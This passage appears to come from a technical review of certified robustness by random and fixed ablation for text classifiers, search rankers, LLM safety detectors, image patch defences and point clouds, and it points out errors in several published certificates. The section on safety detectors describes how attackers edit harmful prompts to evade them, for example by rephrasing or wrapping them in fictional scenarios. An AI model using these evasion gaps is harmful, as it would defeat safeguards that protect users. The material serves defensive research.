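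Training the detector on partial inputs might improve these results, but some copies would still lack a detail needed for the right answer. If a meme depends on one word and one part of the picture, and each copy keeps a random half of the caption and half of the picture, only a quarter of the copies show both. Delattre and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to the picture and replace words at random, which preserves more of the connection between picture and caption. However, their main certificates cover a weaker attacker, who can append words to the caption and make only a limited total change to the picture.

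## What can be certified for text and for language-model safety detectors?

An attacker may replace a few words of a text classifier's input with anything, from a synonym to a deliberate misspelling, and each replaced word counts as one change. Ablation suits the language models behind such classifiers because models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn language by predicting words hidden behind a special mask token. They therefore already have the "no information" symbol that Levine and Feizi had to add to their image networks, and they have been trained extensively on text that contains it.

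The bigger difficulty is that texts are short. In a ten-word sentence, the largest possible radius under a majority vote is 4 words if each copy keeps one word, 2 if it keeps two, 1 if it keeps three or four, and 0 if it keeps five or more. The steps between radii are also wide. With two of the ten words kept, certifying against one changed word requires more than 70% of the votes and certifying against two requires more than 87.8%, so a vote share of 71% gives the same certificate as one of 87%. Zeng and colleagues point out that no two-word text can be certified. Even if each copy keeps only one word, a changed word appears in half of the copies.

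### RanMASK on news and film reviews

For RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on randomly masked texts. They tested it on 1,000 short news articles from AG News, which covers four topics, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews in SST-2, which the classifier labels positive or negative. RanMASK masks the same share of words in every text, so longer texts keep more words. The table also includes the largest possible radius for an AG News article of average length, 43 words.

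| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News reported median radius | Largest possible radius, 43 words | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 | 49.6% | none |

The best reported medians are five words on AG News and two on SST-2. Masking 95% of the words left the AG News median at five but lowered accuracy to 85.8%.

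The calculation of these radii sets $\beta$ equal to $p_A$ and counts one word too many, the two errors that make RanMASK's certificates invalid. The extra word would explain why four of the five AG News medians exceed the largest possible radius.

The two collections differ because a news article usually contains many words that indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a review may depend on only one or two. Suppose "love" is the only word that shows a reviewer's opinion. To certify even one change by majority vote, we must hide each word in more than half of the copies. Most copies then lack "love" and give the base classifier no sign of the opinion. With 90% of the words masked, Zeng and colleagues could not train a useful SST-2 classifier. A certificate for such a review would be wrong anyway, because changing "love" to "hate" should change the label.

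### Filling in the gaps

RanMASK needs a newly trained classifier for each masking rate. MaskPure, by Gietz and Kalita, avoids this by filling in the masked words first, so that an ordinary BERT classifier can label the result. The counting argument still applies because the model that fills the gaps receives only the masked copy, so we can treat it as part of the base classifier.

On AG News, MaskPure was 94.0% accurate with 60% of the words masked and 93.1% accurate with 70% masked. Its reported median radius was two words at both rates, the same as RanMASK's, and the figure has the same flaw. The two systems use different base models, so the small differences in accuracy mean little. Filling in the gaps seems to save training without producing larger certificates.

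Gietz and Kalita also report strong results against actual attacks, but these depend heavily on what the defence returns. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy on AG News to 16.5%. With MaskPure, accuracy was 84.0% when the defence returned only the winning label, but 53.5% when it returned the average of the classifier's scores. Zeng and colleagues had found the same effect with only 5% of the words masked, where accuracy under attack was 68.6% with voting and 13.2% with averaged scores. TextFooler chooses each substitution based on how the scores change, and the output of a vote barely changes until the winning label does. Much of the apparent robustness may therefore come from hiding the scores, and a better attack could remove it.

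### Search rankings

An attacker may edit a low-ranked page so that it climbs into a search engine's top results. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses masking to defend against this. A BERT model scores many masked copies of each document for relevance, from 0 to 1, and the system ranks documents by their average score. Changing $\rho$ words can raise a document's average by at most $\Delta(\rho)$, so the top ten results are safe if the tenth document's average exceeds the eleventh's by at least $\Delta(\rho)$.

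Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content. However, their theorem divides the bound on the rise in average score by the number of possible masks, and $\Delta(\rho)$ already includes that division. Suppose a two-word document scores 0 whichever word is visible. If the attacker replaces one word so that the copy showing it scores 1, the average rises to 0.5, but the theorem's bound on the rise is 0.25.

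The reported radius also looks implausible under the correct condition. The passages in their main dataset average 58 words, so 30% of the content is about 17 words. Even with 90% of the words masked, $\Delta(17)$ is 0.89. The tenth result would need to score 0.89 higher than the eleventh on a scale that ends at 1. Neighbouring search results seldom differ by that much, so the published figures are not guarantees.

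The method seems useful in practice. With 60% masking, the mean reciprocal rank on ordinary queries, which measures how near the top the first correct answer appears, fell only from 34.3% to 34.1%. In a separate test, stuffing a document with words from the query got it into the top ten 92.9% of the time against an undefended BERT ranker. That rate fell to 33.3% with 60% masking and 11.9% with 90%.

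### Detectors that need very few votes

A safety detector flags harmful prompts before a chatbot answers them, and an attacker tries to edit a harmful prompt so that it passes. Chen and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ for the share of harmful-looking copies far below one half, which lets them certify prompts that are too short to certify by majority vote.

The test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. For each masked copy, a separate language model fills in the gaps, and a chatbot with special instructions answers "safe" or "unsafe". The detector classifies a million masked copies of each prompt, and the results give a lower bound on the share flagged, with 99% confidence for each prompt separately. The threshold is 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000.

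For tokens hidden independently with probability $q$, the threshold condition is $p_A - (1 - q^\rho) \ge \tau$. Even if the detector flags every copy, so that $p_A = 1$, this limits the radius to

$$\rho \le \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln q}.$$

At $\tau = 0.000046$, the right-hand side is 4.3 for $q = 0.1$ and 7.2 for $q = 0.25$, so the largest possible radii are 4 and 7 tokens. A majority vote could not certify even one changed token at either masking rate, because that token would be visible in 90% or 75% of the copies.

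With $q = 0.1$, masking gave these average certified radii:

| Detector | Average certified radius (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 |

Replacing tokens at random instead of masking them gave 2.02 for GPT-4o, which fits the theorem that the two certificates are nearly equal when the vocabulary is large.

The averages are well below 4 because certifying each further token requires a much more consistent detector. At this masking rate, the detector must flag just over 90% of the copies for a radius of 1, just over 99% for a radius of 2, just over 99.9% for a radius of 3 and about 99.995% for a radius of 4. These detectors are all older models, and a better one might make fewer mistakes, but no detector could exceed 4.

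To test longer prompts, Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times within one prompt. Random masking then rarely hides every mention of the harmful part, so the detector flags nearly all the masked copies. The average radii for Llama-3-8B rose at first and then levelled off just below the largest possible values.

| Times the request appears | Average radius, $q = 0.1$ | Average radius, $q = 0.25$ |
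|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 |
| Largest possible | 4 | 7 |

Real long prompts are less repetitive, so they may not come so close to the limit.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues let the attacker change only what came after the first ten tokens of each prompt. They kept those ten tokens visible, added padding at the end, and masked only the rest. The average radius was 3.87 tokens at $q = 0.1$, 6.57 at $q = 0.25$ and 12.35 at $q = 0.5$, where the largest possible values are 4, 7 and 14. Heavier masking did less harm because the detector could always read the start of the request. These radii count replaced tokens in the padded text and do not certify a prompt against added text of arbitrary length.

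### The cost of a low threshold

The certificates depend on the threshold being very small. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius at higher thresholds for three of the detectors together, with $q = 0.1$. The table also gives the largest radius that a million unanimous votes could establish.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Largest radius with a million votes | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
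| 0.000046 | 4 | 1.64 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the average is zero for any detector. Only 10% of the copies hide a given changed token, so certifying one change would require the detector to flag every possible copy, and no sample of copies can prove that it does.

A low threshold makes false alarms more likely, because a few wrongly flagged copies are enough for a harmless prompt to reach it. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold using MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions, and classified 100,000 altered copies of each question. If the detector flags none of them, the true share of flagged copies is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence, so they set the threshold at that value. They also told the detector to answer "safe" whenever a request was unclear.

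This doesn't establish how often the detector would raise false alarms in use. As they acknowledge, they chose the threshold on the same questions they used to check it, and the 99% confidence applies to each question separately. Real users also ask about medicines, weapons in films and computer security, where a detector is more likely to misread an incomplete question.

The threshold also means that running the detector takes a lot of computation. Suppose an attacker has pushed a prompt's score down to 0.000046, the lowest the certificate allows. An operator would have to classify about 100,000 copies of that prompt to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flagged copy. The operator would then have to block any prompt with a single flagged copy, so a harmless question whose copies are flagged once in 100,000 times would be blocked 63% of the time.

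A threshold of 0.01 looks more practical because fewer than 500 copies would give the same 99% chance, and the average certified radius would still be 0.89 tokens. Most of these prompts would be certified against one changed token but not two.

### How few words carry the meaning

Better proofs or detectors can raise certified robustness only up to a point, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues define $K$ as the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove to eliminate a prompt's harmful meaning. The correct label can therefore stay the same under at most $K - 1$ arbitrary changes, a limit they call the *Human Bound*. They estimated $K$ themselves for each of the 50 prompts, with nobody else checking the estimates, and got an average bound of 2.12 tokens, barely above GPT-4o's certified 2.00.

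The Human Bound limits how much an input can change while keeping its true label. It limits a detector's certificate only if every prompt that the detector flags within the certified radius is harmful. For example, a detector that flags everything has an unlimited certified radius, even if only a few words carry the meaning.

Their *Bayesian Bound* concerns what masking does to the unaltered prompt. Each copy hides all $K$ critical tokens with probability $q^K$. If the detector never flags such a copy, its vote share is at most $1 - q^K$. Substituting this into the condition for masking gives

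$$q^\rho \ge q^K + \tau,$$

so $\rho$ must be smaller than $K$. With masking, the Bayesian Bound is therefore never above the Human Bound, and it also cannot exceed the largest possible radius. The two bounds are close for short prompts and separate for long ones. Chen and colleagues calculated the Bayesian Bound for random replacement at $q = 0.25$ and found 2.10 tokens for single requests, against a Human Bound of 2.12. With each request repeated five times, the figures were 7.96 and 14.60.

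One of their results exceeds both bounds. When GPT-4o filled in the masked words and Llama-3-8B judged the completed text, the average certified radius was 2.76 tokens. For some prompts, the detector must have flagged copies in which every token marked as critical was hidden. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after someone has changed its critical words. The larger radius therefore may not mean a better detector, since some of the altered prompts the guarantee covers may be harmless.

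Heavier masking reduced the certified radius for short prompts, although it raises the largest possible radius. For Llama-3-8B, the average fell from 1.82 tokens at $q = 0.1$ to 0.94 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.12 at $q = 0.9$. The Bayesian Bound alone does not explain this drop, because a detector that flagged every copy with at least one critical token visible could still reach about $K - 1$ at all of these rates. Real detectors probably need several critical tokens to be visible at once.

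### Is the number of changed words the right measure?

Counting changed pixels is a reasonable measure for photographs, because repainting ten pixels rarely changes what a picture shows. But changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a request for instructions to "hack into" a corporate network becomes harmless when "hack" is replaced with "log". If a detector has a certified radius of even one token for the original request, it is guaranteed to flag the harmless version too.

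Every certificate for a harmful prompt also guarantees that the detector will flag all of that prompt's neighbours, including any harmless ones. This is a smaller problem for a safety detector than for a sentiment classifier, because the mistake is a false alarm rather than a missed attack. But the false alarms affect harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and testing on general chatbot questions would mostly miss them.

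Added text raises the same problem. If a detector uses only the first ten tokens, later text cannot affect its output, so its certified radius against changes there is infinite. But appending "Do not answer this" to a request for bomb-making instructions may reasonably make it harmless, as Chen and colleagues note, and this detector's output would stay the same if the addition came after the tenth token.

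A certificate that counts changed words also leaves out many attacks that preserve the meaning. An attacker can rephrase a request completely or wrap it in a long fictional scenario. Either would far exceed a radius of two tokens and leave the request just as harmful. Insertions and deletions need certificates based on edit distance, but those would not cover a complete rephrasing either.

A defender can instead certify a text against synonym substitutions only, so that every allowed change roughly preserves the meaning. Zeng and colleagues object that the defender would need to know the attacker's list of synonyms. Some attacks choose among 50 candidates per word, others generate replacements with a language model, and others misspell words. A certificate that counts changed words covers all of these. It is most useful against an attacker who must leave most of a text intact, such as a spammer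 who disguises a few telltale words in a long message.

Chen and colleagues suggest measuring changes in meaning instead, and masking important words less often than others. Both would require new proofs. The measure of meaning would have to be defined precisely enough to use in a proof, and the counting argument no longer applies when the chance of masking a word depends on what the text says.

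## When is a fixed set of ablations better than a random one?

Randomized ablation has to estimate its votes from a sample. A defence that uses a short, fixed list of ablations can run the base classifier on every one and count the votes exactly, so its guarantee is certain.

The counting argument barely changes. Suppose that no permitted attack can touch more than $M$ of the ablations on the list. At worst, $M$ votes move from the winning label A to the runner-up B. If A has $n_A$ votes and B has $n_B$, the prediction is safe when

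$$n_A - n_B > 2M.$$

The attacker may know the list, so $M$ has to cover the worst possible choice of changes. A good list keeps $M$ small while leaving enough of the input visible in each ablation.

### Vertical bands against patches

A fixed set of ablations suits attacks with stickers and other patches because the changed pixels are all next to each other. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi keep one vertical band of the picture in each ablation and hide everything else. A picture with $w$ columns has $w$ bands, one starting at each column. Bands that run past the right edge continue from the left.

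A band $s$ columns wide touches a patch $m$ pixels wide if it starts at one of the patch's own $m$ columns or at one of the $s-1$ columns just before them. So $M = m + s - 1$, and the condition is

$$n_A - n_B > 2(m + s - 1).$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 columns. With bands four columns wide, a five-by-five-pixel patch touches 8 of the 32 bands, so A needs a lead of more than 16 votes, such as 25 to 7.

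Scattered pixels do much worse against the same patch. A four-column band shows 128 pixels, but if random ablation kept 128 scattered pixels, 97% of the copies would contain at least one of the 25 changed ones. Random ablation could keep at most 11 pixels to bring this down to 25%, the figure for bands. This is because each scattered pixel is a separate chance to hit the patch, while the pixels in a band mostly hit or miss it together.

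Square blocks have the same advantage. A 12-by-12-pixel block also touches the patch in 25% of its positions and shows slightly more of the picture than the band. But in Levine and Feizi's tests, bands gave slightly better certificates on CIFAR-10 and clearly better ones on MNIST.

Against five-by-five patches on CIFAR-10, the classifier using bands certified 57.6% of the test pictures and had an accuracy of 83.8% when there was no attack. The best earlier method, which computes the range of values that each part of the network could take under attack, certified 30.3% and had an accuracy of 47.8%. On MNIST, the earlier method certified more pictures (60.4%, compared with 52.4% for bands).

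Levine and Feizi also tested bands with sampled votes. Sampling certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 validation pictures, while exact counting certified 57.4%. Exact counting took only 32 runs of the network per picture, while sampling took tens of thousands.

Exact vote counts also make it useful to let the network abstain. Under the majority condition, which the sampled version used, an abstention hurts A as much as a vote for another label. With exact counts for every label, an abstention adds to no label's count. Many bands of an MNIST digit are completely black, and letting the network abstain raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10.

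The guarantee depends heavily on the shape of the patch. A vertical strip of 24 pixels touches only four of the 32 bands, but a horizontal strip of the same size touches 27, so no vote can certify a picture against it.

### Better networks for narrow bands

The certificates also depend on how well the base classifier recognises a picture from one band. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the usual convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide a picture into small square tiles and process them as a set. A transformer can skip tiles that are completely hidden, which reduces computing time.

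On ImageNet, with bands 19 columns wide, certified accuracy against 32-by-32 patches (2% of a picture) was 18.3% for a convolutional network, 31.6% for a transformer of similar size and 38.3% for a larger transformer. The smaller transformer took 14 seconds to process 1,024 pictures, and the convolutional network took 150 seconds.

Increasing the band width from 19 to 37 columns raised the larger transformer's accuracy without an attack from 69.3% to 73.2%, while its certified accuracy stayed at 38%. With the wider bands, a certificate required a lead of more than 136 of the 224 votes, up from more than 100, but certified accuracy didn't fall because the votes also became more consistent.

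In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture while they reduced the visible part in stages, from about 60% to a single band. This raised certified accuracy to 41.7% and ordinary accuracy to 78.6%.

### Hiding the patch instead of the picture

Stronger results have come from the opposite design, which hides a small part of the picture and keeps the rest. *PatchCleanser*, a defence from 2022, uses a fixed grid of masks, placed so that every possible patch fits completely under at least one of them. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, describe its procedure:

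1. Classify the picture under each mask separately. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
3. If no such label stays the same throughout, return the majority label.

A picture gets a certificate if the network labels it correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this check takes 666 runs.

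Suppose an attacker adds a patch and mask 7 covers it. Every copy that includes mask 7 is the same as before the attack, so it still gets the correct label. If another mask gives a wrong label, step 2 rejects it because adding mask 7 restores the correct label. Step 2 accepts the correct label under mask 7 because adding any second mask leaves it unchanged. The defence therefore returns the correct label even if the attacker controls the majority.

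This proof does not use a vote margin, and the network always sees most of the picture. The table compares defences against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the figures for PatchCleanser, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives those for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
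|---|---|---|
| Bands, convolutional network | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Bands, larger transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Bands, transformer trained to reconstruct | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| Masks, PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Masks, PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The weakness of masks is that one wrong label in all those runs loses the certificate. On German traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained network certified only 4.8% of the test pictures. A mask over the centre of a sign can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 limit from an 80 limit. Training the network on pictures partly covered by pairs of the defence's own masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0%.

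*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% on ImageNet with only one round of masks, but this figure is not comparable. Exactly six of its masks cover any given patch. If the labels disagree, its rule returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. Its theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the rule returns the correct label. An attacker might change all but one of the copies where the patch is not covered to the same wrong label. The correct label would then appear seven times, and the rule would return the wrong label.

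*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, that the system will detect an attack but not necessarily recover the right label. It certifies this for almost every picture that its network classifies correctly.

Voting still has an advantage when a picture may already contain a patch. If a vote certifies the patched picture against every patch of that size, the certificate also covers restoring the original pixels, so the clean picture must have the same label. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's test cannot give this guarantee when the patch fools the unprotected network. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the network's label for the unmasked picture.

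Their defence, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once to solve this problem. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches. Among the patched pictures that fooled the unprotected network, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% and PatchCURE for none. But the extra masks lower certified accuracy on clean pictures, where MRCert reached 39.5% for 32-pixel patches, well below PatchCURE.

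### One changed feature, one vote

An attacker who can change pixels anywhere could change one in every band, and no small mask would cover them all. Against this attacker, a fixed list can instead be a *partition*, which puts each element in exactly one group. Hammoudeh and Lowd's version, *feature partition aggregation*, trains a separate submodel on each group and takes a vote.

In a partition, one changed element affects only one submodel, so $M = \rho$ and the certified radius is about half the lead. With $k$ elements in each group there are $d/k$ votes, so the radius is at most about $0.5\,d/k$, even if the vote is unanimous. For random subsets of the same size, the limit is about $0.69\,d/k$. It is higher because random subsets overlap, so some contain several changed elements and the attacker gains nothing from the extra ones, whereas in a partition the attacker can put every change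 in a different group. With 13 pixels per group on MNIST, the limits are about 30 changes for a partition and 40 for random subsets.

Partitions still did better in most of Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests. The table shows each method's best median certified radius, and random ablation uses the runner-up comparison. Ames is a dataset of house prices with 352 features per house.

| Dataset | Random subsets | Partition, ordinary vote | Partition, run-off vote |
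|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| MNIST | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Weather | 1 | 4 | not applicable |
| Ames | 1 | 3 | not applicable |

On the two image datasets, neither method gets close to its maximum possible radius, so the results depend mostly on how often the models are right. The best CIFAR-10 partition had 115 groups of about nine pixels, which allows a radius of up to 57. Random ablation did best when keeping 15 pixels, which allows a radius of up to 45.

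A partition helps with this because each submodel always receives the same pixels and can learn to classify from them, whereas a single ablation network must handle about $10^{33}$ subsets of 15 pixels. The defender can also choose the groups, and spacing each group's pixels evenly across the image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups.

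On the tabular data, the two methods also used different types of model, with decision trees for the partition and linear models for random ablation, because random ablation's training method does not suit trees. The partition still had the higher median radius and accuracy when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models.

Much of the gain on images comes from the *run-off vote*. With an ordinary vote, the partition beats random ablation by one pixel on CIFAR-10 and loses by one on MNIST. The first round of a run-off finds the two labels with the most votes, and in the second round every submodel votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. Suppose four submodels vote for labels 0, 0, 1 and 2. Label 0 leads by only one vote, so an ordinary vote certifies no changes. If the submodel that voted for 2 scores 0 above 1, label 0 wins the run-off 3 to 1, which certifies one change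 if ties go to the lower-numbered label.

The larger radii also came with somewhat lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the partition with a median radius of 13 classified 62.4% of the images correctly, compared with 64.7% for random ablation at its highest median radius of 10. With a median radius of 10, a partition classified 75.0% correctly.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 7 milliseconds with a partition and 5.4 seconds with random ablation. Random ablation used 100,000 random copies of each picture, so a smaller sample would narrow the gap. Training is slower with a partition because there are many submodels. At the best settings for the two image datasets, it took about ten times as long as training one ablation network, although the submodels can train in parallel.

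### Poisoned training data

Unlike random ablation, a partition also protects against an attacker who tampers with the training data. Suppose each feature comes from a different sensor and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker can falsify that sensor's reading in every training example and in the input to be classified. An ablation network learns from all the features, so the false readings could affect any of its votes. In a partition, they affect only the submodel that uses that sensor.

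The guarantee therefore counts each feature once, whether the attacker changes it in the training data, in the test input or in both. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41% of predictions against an attacker who controls any 25 pixel positions, even one who changes those positions in all 50,000 training pictures. Their main theorem assumes that the attacker does not alter the training labels.

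A partition is also less sensitive to the shape of a patch than bands are. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a square patch and for the most and least favourable 24-pixel rectangles.

| Method | 5×5 square | Worst rectangle | Best rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, majority condition | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Random subsets, runner-up comparison | 36.4% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
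| Partition, run-off vote | 41.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Bands | 57.7% | 0% | 72.7% |

Bands are better if the defender knows the attack will be a compact patch, but the partition is safer if the changes could take any shape.

Groups do not have to be disjoint, but finding the best guarantee for overlapping groups is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, overlapping groups sometimes did slightly better than random partitions but often did worse than carefully chosen partitions.

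### Dividing a point cloud

A point cloud has no fixed positions to divide into groups, so *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) hashes each point's coordinates into an effectively random number that decides the point's group. The hash depends only on that point, so adding or deleting a point affects only one group. Moving a point can affect two, because it may leave one group and enter another.

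If $\tau$ is the number of groups that one change can affect, the condition is

$$n_A - n_B > 2\tau\rho,$$

apart from ties. Zhang and colleagues prove that no certificate for this vote can be larger without assumptions about the base classifier. With their 400 groups, a unanimous vote therefore allows about 200 added or deleted points, or about 100 modified ones.

Fixing the random seed of PointGuard, which votes over random subsets of points, would also make its results repeatable. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting certificates are poor, because one added point could affect every sampled subset in the worst case. With fresh random sampling, that case is unlikely enough to fall within the certificate's allowed failure probability, but a certificate for a fixed sample has no such allowance and must account for it.

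On ModelNet40 shapes with 10,000 points each, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% against 50 modified points, while ordinary PointGuard had 0%. Zhang and colleagues set PointGuard to keep 256 points so that the two methods were about equally accurate without an attack. At that setting, PointGuard cannot certify more than 26 modified points, however good the network is.

The comparison probably makes random subsets look worse than they are. PointCert's groups contain about 25 points each and its hash is effectively random, so the groups should resemble random subsets of 25 points, and a network that recognises one kind should recognise the other. Fifty modified points would affect 12% of such random subsets but up to 25% of PointCert's groups, so PointGuard has the advantage on this measure. Zhang and colleagues found that PointGuard was much less accurate with very few points and attributed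 this to sampling error. But with 10,000 votes, that error is only about two percentage points of vote share, so differences in training may also have contributed.

PointCert was also less accurate than PointGuard against an actual attack that deleted thousands of points. Its groups shrink as points disappear, whereas PointGuard still gives the network the same number of points.

### A certificate without a vote

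Box-NN, the nearest-box classifier of Pal and colleagues, avoids both sampling and voting. It assigns a picture to the class of the nearest box, where distance is the number of pixels outside the box's allowed ranges. If the nearest box is at distance $d_1$ and the nearest box of any other class is at distance $d_2$, the prediction is safe against $\rho$ changes when

$$\rho < \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}.$$

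Changing a pixel can increase the first distance by one and reduce the second by one, just as changing an element in a partition can take a vote from A and give it to B. A picture with distances of 5 and 32 therefore has a certified radius of 13.

On MNIST, Box-NN's median certified radius is 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best partition and 10 for the best random ablation. On Fashion-MNIST it is 22, compared with 16 for random ablation with the majority condition. Box-NN does worse when the attacker can change only a few pixels, because it is less accurate on unaltered pictures.

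More generally, Pal and colleagues prove that if any classifier is robust to sparse changes, at least one class must have most of its pictures concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images. Boxes are a simple way to describe such regions, but they are hard to learn. A pixel's contribution to the distance jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of its range, so gradient-based training needs a smoother substitute. This worked on the two simple datasets, but Pal and colleagues report that training becomes harder on more complicated ones.
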